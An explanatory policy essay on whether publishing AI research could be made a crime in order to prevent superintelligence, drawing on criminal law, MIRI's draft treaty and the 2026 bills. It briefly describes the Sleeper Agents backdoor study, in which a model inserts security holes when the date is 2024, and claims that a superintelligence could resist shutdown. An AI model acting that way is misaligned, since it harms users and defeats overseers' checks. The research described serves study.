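# Could Publishing AI Research Be Made a Crime as Preparation for Superintelligence?

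## Publishing AI research and the idea of a prohibited project

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several companies are openly working towards one. Some legislators and campaigners want governments to ban it before anyone succeeds, because they doubt anyone could control it. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind a British bill, told Parliament that such a system could resist attempts to shut it down, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If Sobel is right, a ban that applied only to a running superintelligence would come too late, because its makers might be unable to shut it down.

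So the people who draft these bans also try to cover earlier steps. An American bill would also forbid less powerful systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as an ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Other proposals cover chips and large training runs, and at least one draft treaty covers research.

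AI researchers post papers on free public servers, often before any journal has reviewed them, and many also post their code. If building superintelligence became a crime, a state might treat some of those papers as steps in the prohibited project and prosecute authors who had no part in building anything.

### What a published result contains

A developer trains a language model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until it predicts the text well. Training runs on specialised chips, and engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Computation is expensive, so researchers work hard to use it more efficiently.

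An algorithmic advance is a better method that yields more capability from the same computation. It may be a new model design, a better recipe for the data or a change in the training procedure. The best-known case dates from 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation programs of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another, which made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani and colleagues' design, the transformer, instead compares all the words of a sentence with one another at the same time. On a standard test of English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in their comparison, a combination of several models, scored 26.4 and by their estimate needed more than three times as much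 computation to train. They also released their code, and most large language models since have used some version of the transformer.

A scaling result is a measured rule for how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computation. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the most influential one in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation spent on training and the model size is chosen to suit it. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent.

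The scaling rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 was useful because a developer could estimate what a far larger model would achieve before paying for it. Later that year OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its earlier model, GPT-2. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a costly mistake in the rule, which had led developers to build models that were too large and train them on too little text. Their own model, with 70 billion parameters, beat one four times its size that had used about the same computation. Because Kaplan and colleagues had published the rule, outsiders could test and correct it.

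If a laboratory uses a result of either kind privately, its rivals gain nothing until an employee changes jobs or somebody else makes the same discovery. Publication gives everyone the method and evidence that it works. The evidence can be more useful than the idea, because research groups have plenty of plausible ideas and most of them fail in testing. If the authors release code, readers also avoid much of the work of rebuilding the method, including the search for small settings that papers tend to leave out and that may have taken months to find. The reader who gains most may be one the authors never had in mind, such as a company with a hundred thousand chips that can apply a saving demonstrated at a university to a model no university could train.

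In a fictional case, referred to here as the example paper, a university group finds a way to train language models to the same result with one third of the usual computation. The group writes up the method and the tests that support it, and puts the code in a public repository. It has no duty of secrecy, because no company paid for the work and no government classified it. The researchers wanted to train decent models on a university budget and have no wish to build superintelligence. They tested the method only on models small enough for them to afford, so nobody yet knows whether the full saving holds in the largest training runs.

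Others can use the saving in two ways. A hospital research unit that needs a model of a certain quality can get it for a third of the price. A leading AI company would more likely keep its budget and get the effect of three times the computation, which on the 2020 curve lowers the loss by about 5 per cent (3^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95). That percentage is a weak guide to what the resulting model could do, because loss measures prediction rather than ability, and fairly small drops in loss have sometimes come with abilities that earlier models lacked.

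### How criminal law treats early steps

Criminal law distinguishes preparing for a crime from attempting it. A man who only thinks about breaking into a house has committed no offence. If he studies the street and buys a crowbar, that is preparation, which as a rule is not a crime either. To be guilty of an attempt in England, he must have done something "more than merely preparatory", while US federal courts require a "substantial step" towards the crime, which can come somewhat earlier. Forcing the crowbar into a window frame is an attempt under either rule, even if an alarm scares him off before he steals anything.

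Under English law, a person can come very close to committing a crime without being guilty of attempting it. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not yet gone inside.

A legislature that finds this too late can create a preparatory offence, which makes an early step toward a crime an offence in itself. In England, the Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence, known as going equipped, to carry a tool away from home for use in a burglary. The police can therefore arrest someone carrying a crowbar before he attempts a burglary. They still have to show that the crowbar was for that purpose, so a builder who carries one for work commits no offence.

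Facilitation means making it easier for someone else to commit a crime. In many legal systems, a friend who lends a ladder for a burglary is guilty even without entering the house, mainly because the friend knew about the plan. A hobbyist who publishes a video on how to open a popular make of lock in ten seconds also makes burglary easier. The video's viewers include locksmiths, a few burglars, and householders who then buy a better lock. But the hobbyist wants no burglary and knows of none in particular, so the hobbyist would usually not be guilty under ordinary criminal law.

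A legislature could change that by requiring only recklessness instead of intention or knowledge. Recklessness means going ahead while disregarding a serious risk that one's act will cause the prohibited result. The researchers who published the example paper are in much the same position as the hobbyist. They have made something easier for a very large audience, and somebody in that audience may be building what the law forbids. Whether they have committed a crime would depend almost entirely on how broadly the legislature had defined facilitation and how little awareness of the risk it required. Legislators already face this choice, because the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's draft of the British legislation, covers both facilitation and recklessness.

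### Stopping a paper and punishing its author

A state that objects to a paper can act before or after publication. Prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. A judge may forbid a magazine to print an article, as a US federal judge did in 1979 with one about the hydrogen bomb, or a regulation may require authors to get official permission first. An editor who defies the judge's order can go to prison for the defiance alone. Subsequent punishment is a penalty imposed after publication. The author is free to publish, and a prosecutor who seeks a penalty must prove in court that the publication broke the law.

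Prior restraint can keep a technical paper's method secret if officials hear of the paper in time, and a licensing system can ensure this only by requiring authors to submit their work in advance. Punishment after publication cannot make the method secret again. Readers around the world would have copied the code from the example paper long before a trial, and the penalty could only discourage the next group. Yet American courts have been more hostile to prior restraint than to later punishment, so a legislature that wanted to control AI papers would find punishment easier to defend, though it is less effective.

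### Where the law stands in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has banned superintelligence, although legislators in both countries proposed to do so in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, unveiled the American bill on 23 September. Their public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules, and up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate either. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, under a procedure that lets a backbench MP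 make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. Ministers have left open the possibility of narrower measures against national-security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Burnham has since called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI, which do not include a ban, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

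No country is known to punish the publication of AI research as such. A British prosecutor would have no specialised statute to use. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found in November that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten gaps in the law. The European Union has a general AI statute, the AI Act, but it exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Publishing can still break other laws. An employee who publishes an employer's trade secrets may commit a crime, as may an official who publishes classified work or an exporter who sends controlled technology abroad without a licence. Those offences depend on a duty of secrecy or an export rule,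 not on the subject being AI. The example paper was written in the open and under no such duty, so publishing it would carry little risk of prosecution under these laws.

People who want to prevent superintelligence disagree about whether it should be a crime to publish capability-enhancing research, which lets developers build more able systems, or equally able ones more cheaply. Some would make it a crime, in line with a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Others would leave publication unrestricted and apply the law to those who build and run the largest systems. A middle group would keep the most dangerous results secret, through government classification or the laboratories' own restraint, without prosecuting authors.

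## The case for making publication a crime

MIRI's case for restricting research starts from the prediction that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check or correct the goals it ends up with. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful company is as dangerous as a careless one, and a ban has to hold everywhere until researchers solve this problem, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

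No one knows how close the danger is. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so the sensible thing is to brake now. MIRI therefore proposes low limits. Its ceiling for a training run, 10^24 FLOP, is below what developers had already used to train some public models by 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

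### Why limits on computation need limits on research

Chips are the easiest part of AI to police. They are expensive physical objects, a handful of companies make nearly all of them, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a town. MIRI's plan therefore begins with computing power. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites and ban training runs above a set ceiling. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan calls the training limits alone "a solid start".

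But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI would keep improving if governments held computation fixed while methods improved. A limit on computation could therefore weaken quickly. Their plan would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, these chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which makes a secret attempt to reach the ceiling unattractive. With the method in the example paper, they could produce an equally good model in eight months. If methods then improved threefold every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research, the same chips could do it in about nine days after three more years.

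A regulator could lower the ceiling to keep pace, and MIRI's plan allows for that. Scher and colleagues object that the ceiling would eventually cover ordinary home computers, which governments may be unable to monitor and, in their view, should not. This gives the research ban a civil-liberties argument, because watching some tens of thousands of specialists would intrude on far fewer people than watching everyone who owns a computer.

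They also worry about sudden jumps. They estimate that the transformer delivered about two years of ordinary progress at once, and inspectors might get no warning of the next invention like it. A very different approach to AI could need so little computation that no limit on chips would stop it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the concern about hardware, forecasting that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible machines in the long run. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on MIRI's agreement and would likewise restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or helps developers train one model across many scattered sites.

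A state can seize chips and halt a training run, but it cannot recall a published method. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect even inside a company because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Scher expects that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knew, which might be several months behind.

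Scher also argues that a criminal ban would deter most people from the work. Scher expects that researchers would generally obey the law, many would come to see the work as shameful, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate is for a ban on doing the research, and it does not separate the effect of punishing publication from the effect of closing the laboratories. A company that depends on investors is also easier to deter than an academic who thinks the ban is wrong.

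### What the draft treaty would forbid

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is the first full text of the ban. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to run the system and require each member state to make its own laws comply.

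In Article I, states promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, they also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty". The words "as described in this Treaty" tie an otherwise vague phrase to the activities that later articles specify. The drafters modeled the promise on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but made it stricter, because four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it, and the drafters think that even one superintelligence would be too many.

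Article II defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that ability, but wouldn't need to, because the article presumes that anyone who develops AI without the agency's authorisation and in breach of the training limits was trying to create superintelligence. Article IV sets those limits. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to be reported to the agency, and does not restrict smaller runs. So the presumption applies to people who train models, whatever they publish. The university group in the example would avoid it by keeping each test below 10^22 FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s, however useful its method turned out to be.

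Article VIII would catch the paper by another route. It creates a category called Restricted Research, with five kinds of work in it:

- improvements to the methods behind leading models that would make the models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
- ways of training models across scattered machines or on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning, in which systems learn from data;
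- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The example paper clearly belongs to the first kind. The treaty's definition of methods covers model designs, data selection and training procedures, with no exception for a group that wants cheaper models for a university or a hospital. It excludes techniques that do not alter a trained model, such as writing better prompts.

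The agency's Research Controls division would sort Restricted Research into Controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and Banned work. The article gives the division no test for telling them apart. Under Article III, the agency's director-general could also immediately change the boundaries of Restricted Research, for up to thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. States may not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research, including by "teaching" and "publishing".

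Article IX requires each state to have an agency keep in touch with researchers who work near the forbidden areas, and to impose penalties strong enough to deter them, changing its laws if necessary. Each state must also set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of banned results. The international agency could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research.

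A note to Article IX goes further and invites states to consider extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, those crimes include extermination and enslavement. The word "deliberately" means the note would not cover the university group.

### What MIRI changed in November 2025

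Two months after the book came out, Scher and colleagues published a revised text. They called it an agreement instead of a treaty, gave control of it to the United States and China, and narrowed the research article. Improvements in training now count as Restricted Research only if they would "significantly increase" a general-purpose system's capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. Methods for scattered training count if they would let people develop ASI outside monitored sites or were designed specifically to evade the thresholds. Approaches other than machine learning lost their separate entry, leaving four kinds of Restricted Research, but the article's opening paragraph still covers those approaches. The two entries on chips hardly changed.

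Scher and colleagues also added express permission for applied research that does not advance general abilities, in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only the techniques on a new whitelist. Under Article IX, officials would still monitor researchers' employment, but the article no longer mentions their whereabouts. The ban on teaching and publishing Banned Research remained.

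It is unclear whether the example paper would now be lawful. It cuts computation by two thirds, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether that is a dramatic reduction. By MIRI's figures, this equals one ordinary year of progress, which does not sound dramatic, but the case for the ban is that a few such years would undo the limits on computation. The commentary on the article is much broader than the article itself. Scher and colleagues write that the ban "would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would include the example paper. Officials could not follow both the article and the commentary. Scher's 2026 paper on verification does not resolve the matter, because it leaves open which research a state should forbid.

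### From a treaty to a prosecution

Neither text could send an author to prison by itself, because a treaty binds the states that join it. In Britain a treaty creates no offence until Parliament legislates, and American federal prosecutors need an Act of Congress. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, for example, and Congress passed a criminal statute to carry it out in 1998. Prosecutors later used that statute against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on another woman's car door and letterbox. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because it did not believe Congress had meant to reach such a local crime. Whether an AI author could be convicted would similarly depend on the domestic statute and how judges read it.

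Articles VIII and IX of MIRI's texts also do not expressly require a state to punish a private person for publishing. The ban on publishing in Article VIII applies to states. Article IX requires penalties for people "conducting Restricted Research", a phrase loose enough to include the Controlled work that Article VIII allows. The drafters clearly want states to stop private publication, since Article I forbids states to permit activities that materially advance towards ASI, and Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions might begin with the publication and funding of research. Still, a government could argue that punishing the research was enough to meet its obligations. The university group would then be guilty of doing the research even if it never published, and any paper it did publish would be evidence against it.

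To make publication itself an offence, a legislature would have to define publication. Posting code would probably count, and a lecture might. The statute would have to refer to the international list of Banned Research and, since officials could change the list overnight, specify which version applied and how an author could find out. It would also have to specify whether an author must know that the work is on the list or whether recklessness is enough. Without some protection for people who report accidental discoveries, researchers would have good reason to hide them.

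The presumption in Article II would be of little use to a prosecutor because it covers training that breaks the limits, not the publication of papers. An American court would be wary of it even in a case about a training run. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court set aside a homicide conviction because jurors might have taken the judge's instructions to mean that the law presumed the defendant's intent, which the Constitution required the prosecution to prove. English courts sometimes let Parliament place the burden of proof on a defendant, but they examine whether doing so is fair.

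A legislature could avoid the problem by leaving aim out of the offence. If the crime were knowingly publishing Banned Research, a prosecutor would not have to show that the author wanted a superintelligence or that anyone was building one. The publishing ban in Article VIII already does not mention purpose. Scher accepts that the agreement leaves most enforcement details to states and that penalties could plausibly include prison. Scher also lists a possible verification measure that would be a prior restraint, requiring high-risk researchers to submit results for official review before publishing them.

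### The precedents

In the 2025 talk, Scher answered the many people who call a ban on AI research unthinkable by saying it is "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some kinds of research. The closest precedent that MIRI cites is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act makes information about nuclear weapons Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. It also provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosure. Scher and colleagues propose that the Research Controls division decide case by case which AI research to restrict, as American officials do for nuclear secrets.

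Their other precedents are milder. American export rules can require a licence for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, and until 1996 the government used such rules to restrict encryption. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary limits on genetic engineering, including a halt to some especially dangerous experiments. A centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and MIRI cites it as evidence that states can use money as well as punishment. Scher also cited the 2014 pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, in the talk.

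Most of these are much weaker than a criminal ban on open publication. A patent applicant has asked the government for something, the Asilomar limits were voluntary, and, as Scher pointed out, the 2014 pause withheld money without forbidding the work. The nuclear rule does apply to a private person who discovers a secret independently and wants to publish it. But MIRI concedes in its commentary that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

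Scher acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI development, and the advances that make an AI more dangerous also make it more useful. The second difference makes nuclear weapons a weaker precedent for restricting papers. Few people outside a weapons programme have any use for a bomb design, but a hospital can use a cheaper training method as soon as it is published.

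### The charge of authoritarianism

A system that tracks researchers and decides what they may publish would be useful to a repressive government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they expect that without an agreement, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, one to ten people might hold unprecedented economic and military power, and nobody else might ever be able to remove them. They argue that an agreement preventing this would give countries time to create better institutions. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They argue that shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

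The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that superintelligence is likely to arrive without a ban. Anyone who doubts this would be giving the state powers over researchers now to protect against something that may never happen. Scher and colleagues also compare their whole agreement with no agreement at all. A government could instead monitor chips and forbid large training runs without restricting papers. That would make it much harder for ten people to end up owning a superintelligence, so a defender of the publication ban would have to show what punishing authors adds. MIRI's best answer is the earlier one, that better methods would gradually make the limits on computation ineffective.

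Scher warned again in 2026 that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the means of verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The thirty-day emergency power increases this risk, because a hostile official might be able to silence a laboratory just by reclassifying its subject.

### Other campaigners

Like MIRI, PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, proposes limits on publication, but only as a long-term policy to consider. It suggests that governments might limit the publication of more efficient training algorithms, and of improvements in how finished models run, by means similar to those they use against illegal pornography. But research would be harder to police, because it can take experts and a good deal of testing to tell whether a training method is an important advance,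 while a police officer can usually recognise an illegal image on sight.

ControlAI's plans focus on the people who build and run AI systems. *A Narrow Path* proposes national measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions to keep control from collapsing, and then research into controllable AI. Its outline of these phases does not include a ban on publishing. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* includes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on precursors such as automated AI research, and a licensing system.

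ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had nonetheless seen that methods matter. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, a draft treaty Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil in 2023, defines "algorithmic improvement" to include advances in methods that reduce the computation required. ControlAI's approach puts authors at risk mainly through the facilitation and recklessness clauses in its draft British bill.

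## The case for leaving publication free

The people who would leave publication free include libertarians, civil-liberties lawyers, academic AI researchers and some critics of the 2026 bills. Much of their writing is about AI models or regulation in general rather than research or publishing.

On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposed the proposal in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because it seemed to be a permanent ban on research by one country acting alone. Marcus accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for some years, and supported a federal AI agency. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because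 more capable systems could speed up medicine and science (ITIF, 2026).

In November, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason to the bill's wording, which would outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen was writing about people who develop, possess, fund or deploy systems, but the same wording would be more troubling in a law about papers, since almost any good result in machine learning could lead to something more capable.

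The most explicit text on publishing dates from 2024, when the newsletter From the New World presented a draft federal law, written with the policy analyst Dean Ball and the lawyer Van Lindberg, to stop states from imposing "de-facto bans on open research and publishing". The draft was aimed at SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse. It did not regulate papers, but its critics feared that nobody could meet this requirement for a model that anyone can download and alter.

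### Finding mistakes in the open

Scientists publish partly so that others can find their mistakes, and AI research contains many. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

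Ronald Bailey applied this reasoning to AI as a whole in a March 2023 Reason article opposing a six-month pause on AI research. Bailey wrote that people "advance through trial and error" and would do the same with AI.

That assumes people survive the error. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), takes a similar view in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Airlines have become safer by studying crashes, but someone who agrees with Scholz can't expect to learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way.

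Defenders of openness can reply that a paper is not a superintelligence, that a mistaken paper does little harm, and that critics can read it before anyone builds what it describes. This is a good answer for mistaken papers, but supporters of a ban worry mostly about correct ones. If the method in the example paper works as reported, reviewers will have nothing to correct, and their checks will show every developer that the saving is real. Corrections can also help developers, as when DeepMind's correction of the 2020 scaling rule showed everyone how to get a better model from the same computation.

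The argument from error is therefore much stronger for research into how models fail or deceive people than for research that makes training cheaper, although the two are sometimes hard to separate.

### Checking the companies

Openness can also help outsiders check powerful companies. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and hundreds of others signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They accepted that criminals can abuse openly available models but argued that the same is true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They wanted independent researchers to be free to study AI and share their findings. The signatories were mainly defending models that anyone can download, but their argument also applies to methods, because a regulator or journalist will struggle to judge a company's account of its system if only the company knows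 how the system was made.

Outsiders can still learn a lot by testing the finished product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They had no access to the programs' inner workings, but found that the programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

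But tests like these can miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An outsider who never tried the 2024 date would have found nothing wrong, but would have known where to look if they had known how the model was trained.

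The trouble with this argument is that companies that are free to publish can choose not to. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Inspectors would learn more from a law that gave them confidential access than from a freedom that companies decline to use. Outsiders already assess closed companies to some extent. According to Schlangen's article, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated this November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

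A state that banned publication could still have AI companies inspected, but it would lose the academics who rebuild a company's method from scratch and publicly report what is wrong with it. Inspectors depend on a government for their powers or on the company for access, and either may want to keep a bad result private.

### Who keeps the knowledge

Secrecy does not stop people from using a method. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 around the world while keeping private how it built the model, and this hurt outside researchers who might have tested or improved it. If a law banned only publication, large companies could keep making advances for their own use. University groups like the one in the example would suffer most, because they depend on other people's published work and have no product that would let them profit from a secret.

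Some defenders of openness also argue that it helps America compete with China. In *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts a decentralised culture of argument and experiment among America's advantages. It says the Chinese Communist Party cannot fully enjoy the same benefits because it fears where open inquiry leads. R Street was defending free speech generally, including the legal protection of online platforms.

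MIRI answers the first point by proposing to stop the research as well as the papers, so companies that obeyed would have no new secrets to hoard. To the second, it replies that being ahead of China does not help in a race towards something that neither country could control. The second reply is convincing if MIRI is right about the danger. The first is weaker, because MIRI's plan would let Controlled research continue under monitoring. The people permitted to do it, and the officials who decide what is too dangerous, would know things that other scientists could not. MIRI objects to a handful of people controlling a superintelligence, so a defender of openness can reasonably ask how many people would have access to the agency's files.

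### How a ban could spread

Civil-liberties groups have seen laws used against researchers whom legislators probably never had in mind. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to fight piracy. The Act bans tools for getting round copy protection. Two years later a music-industry group invited the public to try to break its experimental protection for recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues succeeded and wrote a paper explaining how. The industry group warned them by letter that publication could expose them to legal action under the Act, and they withdrew the paper from a conference in April 2001. After the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took up their case, the industry said it had never intended to sue, and Felten's team presented the work that August.

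EFF also represented three MIT students who planned to describe flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards at a hackers' conference in 2008. The transit authority relied on a federal anti-hacking law, and a judge ordered the students not to give the talk. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge refused to extend the order. The record industry and the subway both had a security interest to protect, but they also had weak products that the papers would expose.

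The American Civil Liberties Union's *Science Under Siege* (2005) objected more broadly to restrictions the government had placed on science after the attacks of September 2001. These included labels such as "sensitive but unclassified", which officials could apply to information that did not qualify as secret.

A ban on AI research could be misused in a similar way. A study that exposes a serious flaw in a leading model may have to describe how developers trained it and how they could train it better. An embarrassed company could then tell the authorities that the study contains forbidden methods. The researchers might drop the paper rather than risk prosecution, even if they would have won in court.

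Supporters of a ban can point out that Felten and the students were both free to speak in the end. Legislators can also limit abuse with precise definitions, independent courts and a defence for people who report dangers. Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, told Congress that regulating AI could endanger the creation of knowledge, according to FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech* (2024). But FIRE accepts that some new AI laws may be justified where existing law leaves a gap, and says they should be "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct". FIRE was referring to laws about AI tools and what they produce.

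A ban on publishing AI research would have trouble meeting that standard. MIRI's version is broad, and officials would have to revise its list as methods changed. A narrow and stable list would be harder to abuse, but researchers would soon find useful methods not on it.

### The American rule since 1985

The US government faced a similar dispute in the 1970s and early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons, and some wanted tighter control over papers and conferences. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. In 1982, Corson's panel concluded that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

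The panel did allow for limited controls on unclassified university research if a technology met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use. It had to have military applications, either directly or through production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. Finally, the United States had to be the only source of the information, or other friendly countries that had it had to guard it equally well. AI training methods would probably meet the first two conditions today, but they would have difficulty meeting the last because researchers in many countries publish them, including those at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

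President Ronald Reagan set a simpler rule in *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985). The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from industrial development and company secrets. If national security requires control of such research at universities and laboratories with federal funding, the government must classify it, which means formally making it secret. The funding agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically. A scientist therefore usually knows at the outset whether the work is secret, and can turn down the grant.

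*Physics Today* welcomed the policy in an editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, and credited scientists with fighting hard for it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. The directive bars agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can override the rule by passing a law.

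The policy has lasted through several scares. After the 2001 attacks, scientists made poliovirus artificially, which added to worries about what researchers should publish, but the directive was still federal policy when the Congressional Research Service (2003) reviewed the debate. Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, reaffirmed it in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2024 that its principles remained valid, even though China had become a major competitor and academic research had moved closer to commercial use. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that those principles still largely governed federal research, though biology has additional controls, some of which apply to fundamental research.

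Directive 189 appears to remain the basis of policy in December 2026, though the government is watching researchers more closely. In its August *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House says American research "remains open" and promises to reduce excessive classification. It also plans automated vetting of funding proposals, continuous monitoring of some projects and a ban on fundamental research funding for listed Chinese military companies. The Pentagon asked 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties on the day the strategy was released, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

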